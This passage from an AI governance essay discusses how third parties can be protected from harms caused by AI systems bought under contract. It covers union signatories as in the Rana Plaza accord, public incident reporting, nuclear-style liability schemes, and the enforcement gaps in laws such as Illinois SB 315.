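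Another method is to have an organisation that represents the outsiders sign the contract as a party. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a binding safety agreement with trade unions. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand settled such a case for $2.3 million, most of it for factory repairs. A patients' association could take this role in a hospital's contract. This method works less well for severe misuse, because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, and no vendor would accept unlimited claims from anyone in the world.

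Public reporting helps outsiders who cannot sue. If the city had to publish test results and serious incidents, residents could press it to suspend the chatbot, and other cities using the same product would get a warning. Public reporting failed under Local Law 144 because the people with something to hide decided whether they had to report. A buyer can do better by publishing the reports itself and saying publicly when a vendor has sent none. Details of a working attack should stay confidential until the vendor has fixed the weakness.

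Statute is the only one of these responses that binds companies that never agreed to it, and the parties to a contract cannot waive it. It can give victims a legal claim, or let a regulator act before anyone is hurt. Legislators can also provide for losses larger than any one company could pay. US nuclear law requires reactor operators to carry insurance and, after a large accident, to contribute to a shared fund. In return, it caps their total liability. A similar scheme for the most capable AI models would give third parties a source of compensation, though insurers have far less evidence for estimating the chance of an AI disaster.

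A statute still needs someone to enforce it. Illinois's SB 315 allows only the attorney general to enforce its penalties, and New York City passed its law on hiring tools without ensuring that officials would look for violations. Letting injured people sue would reduce dependence on one office, but many would first have to learn that an AI system contributed to the harm.
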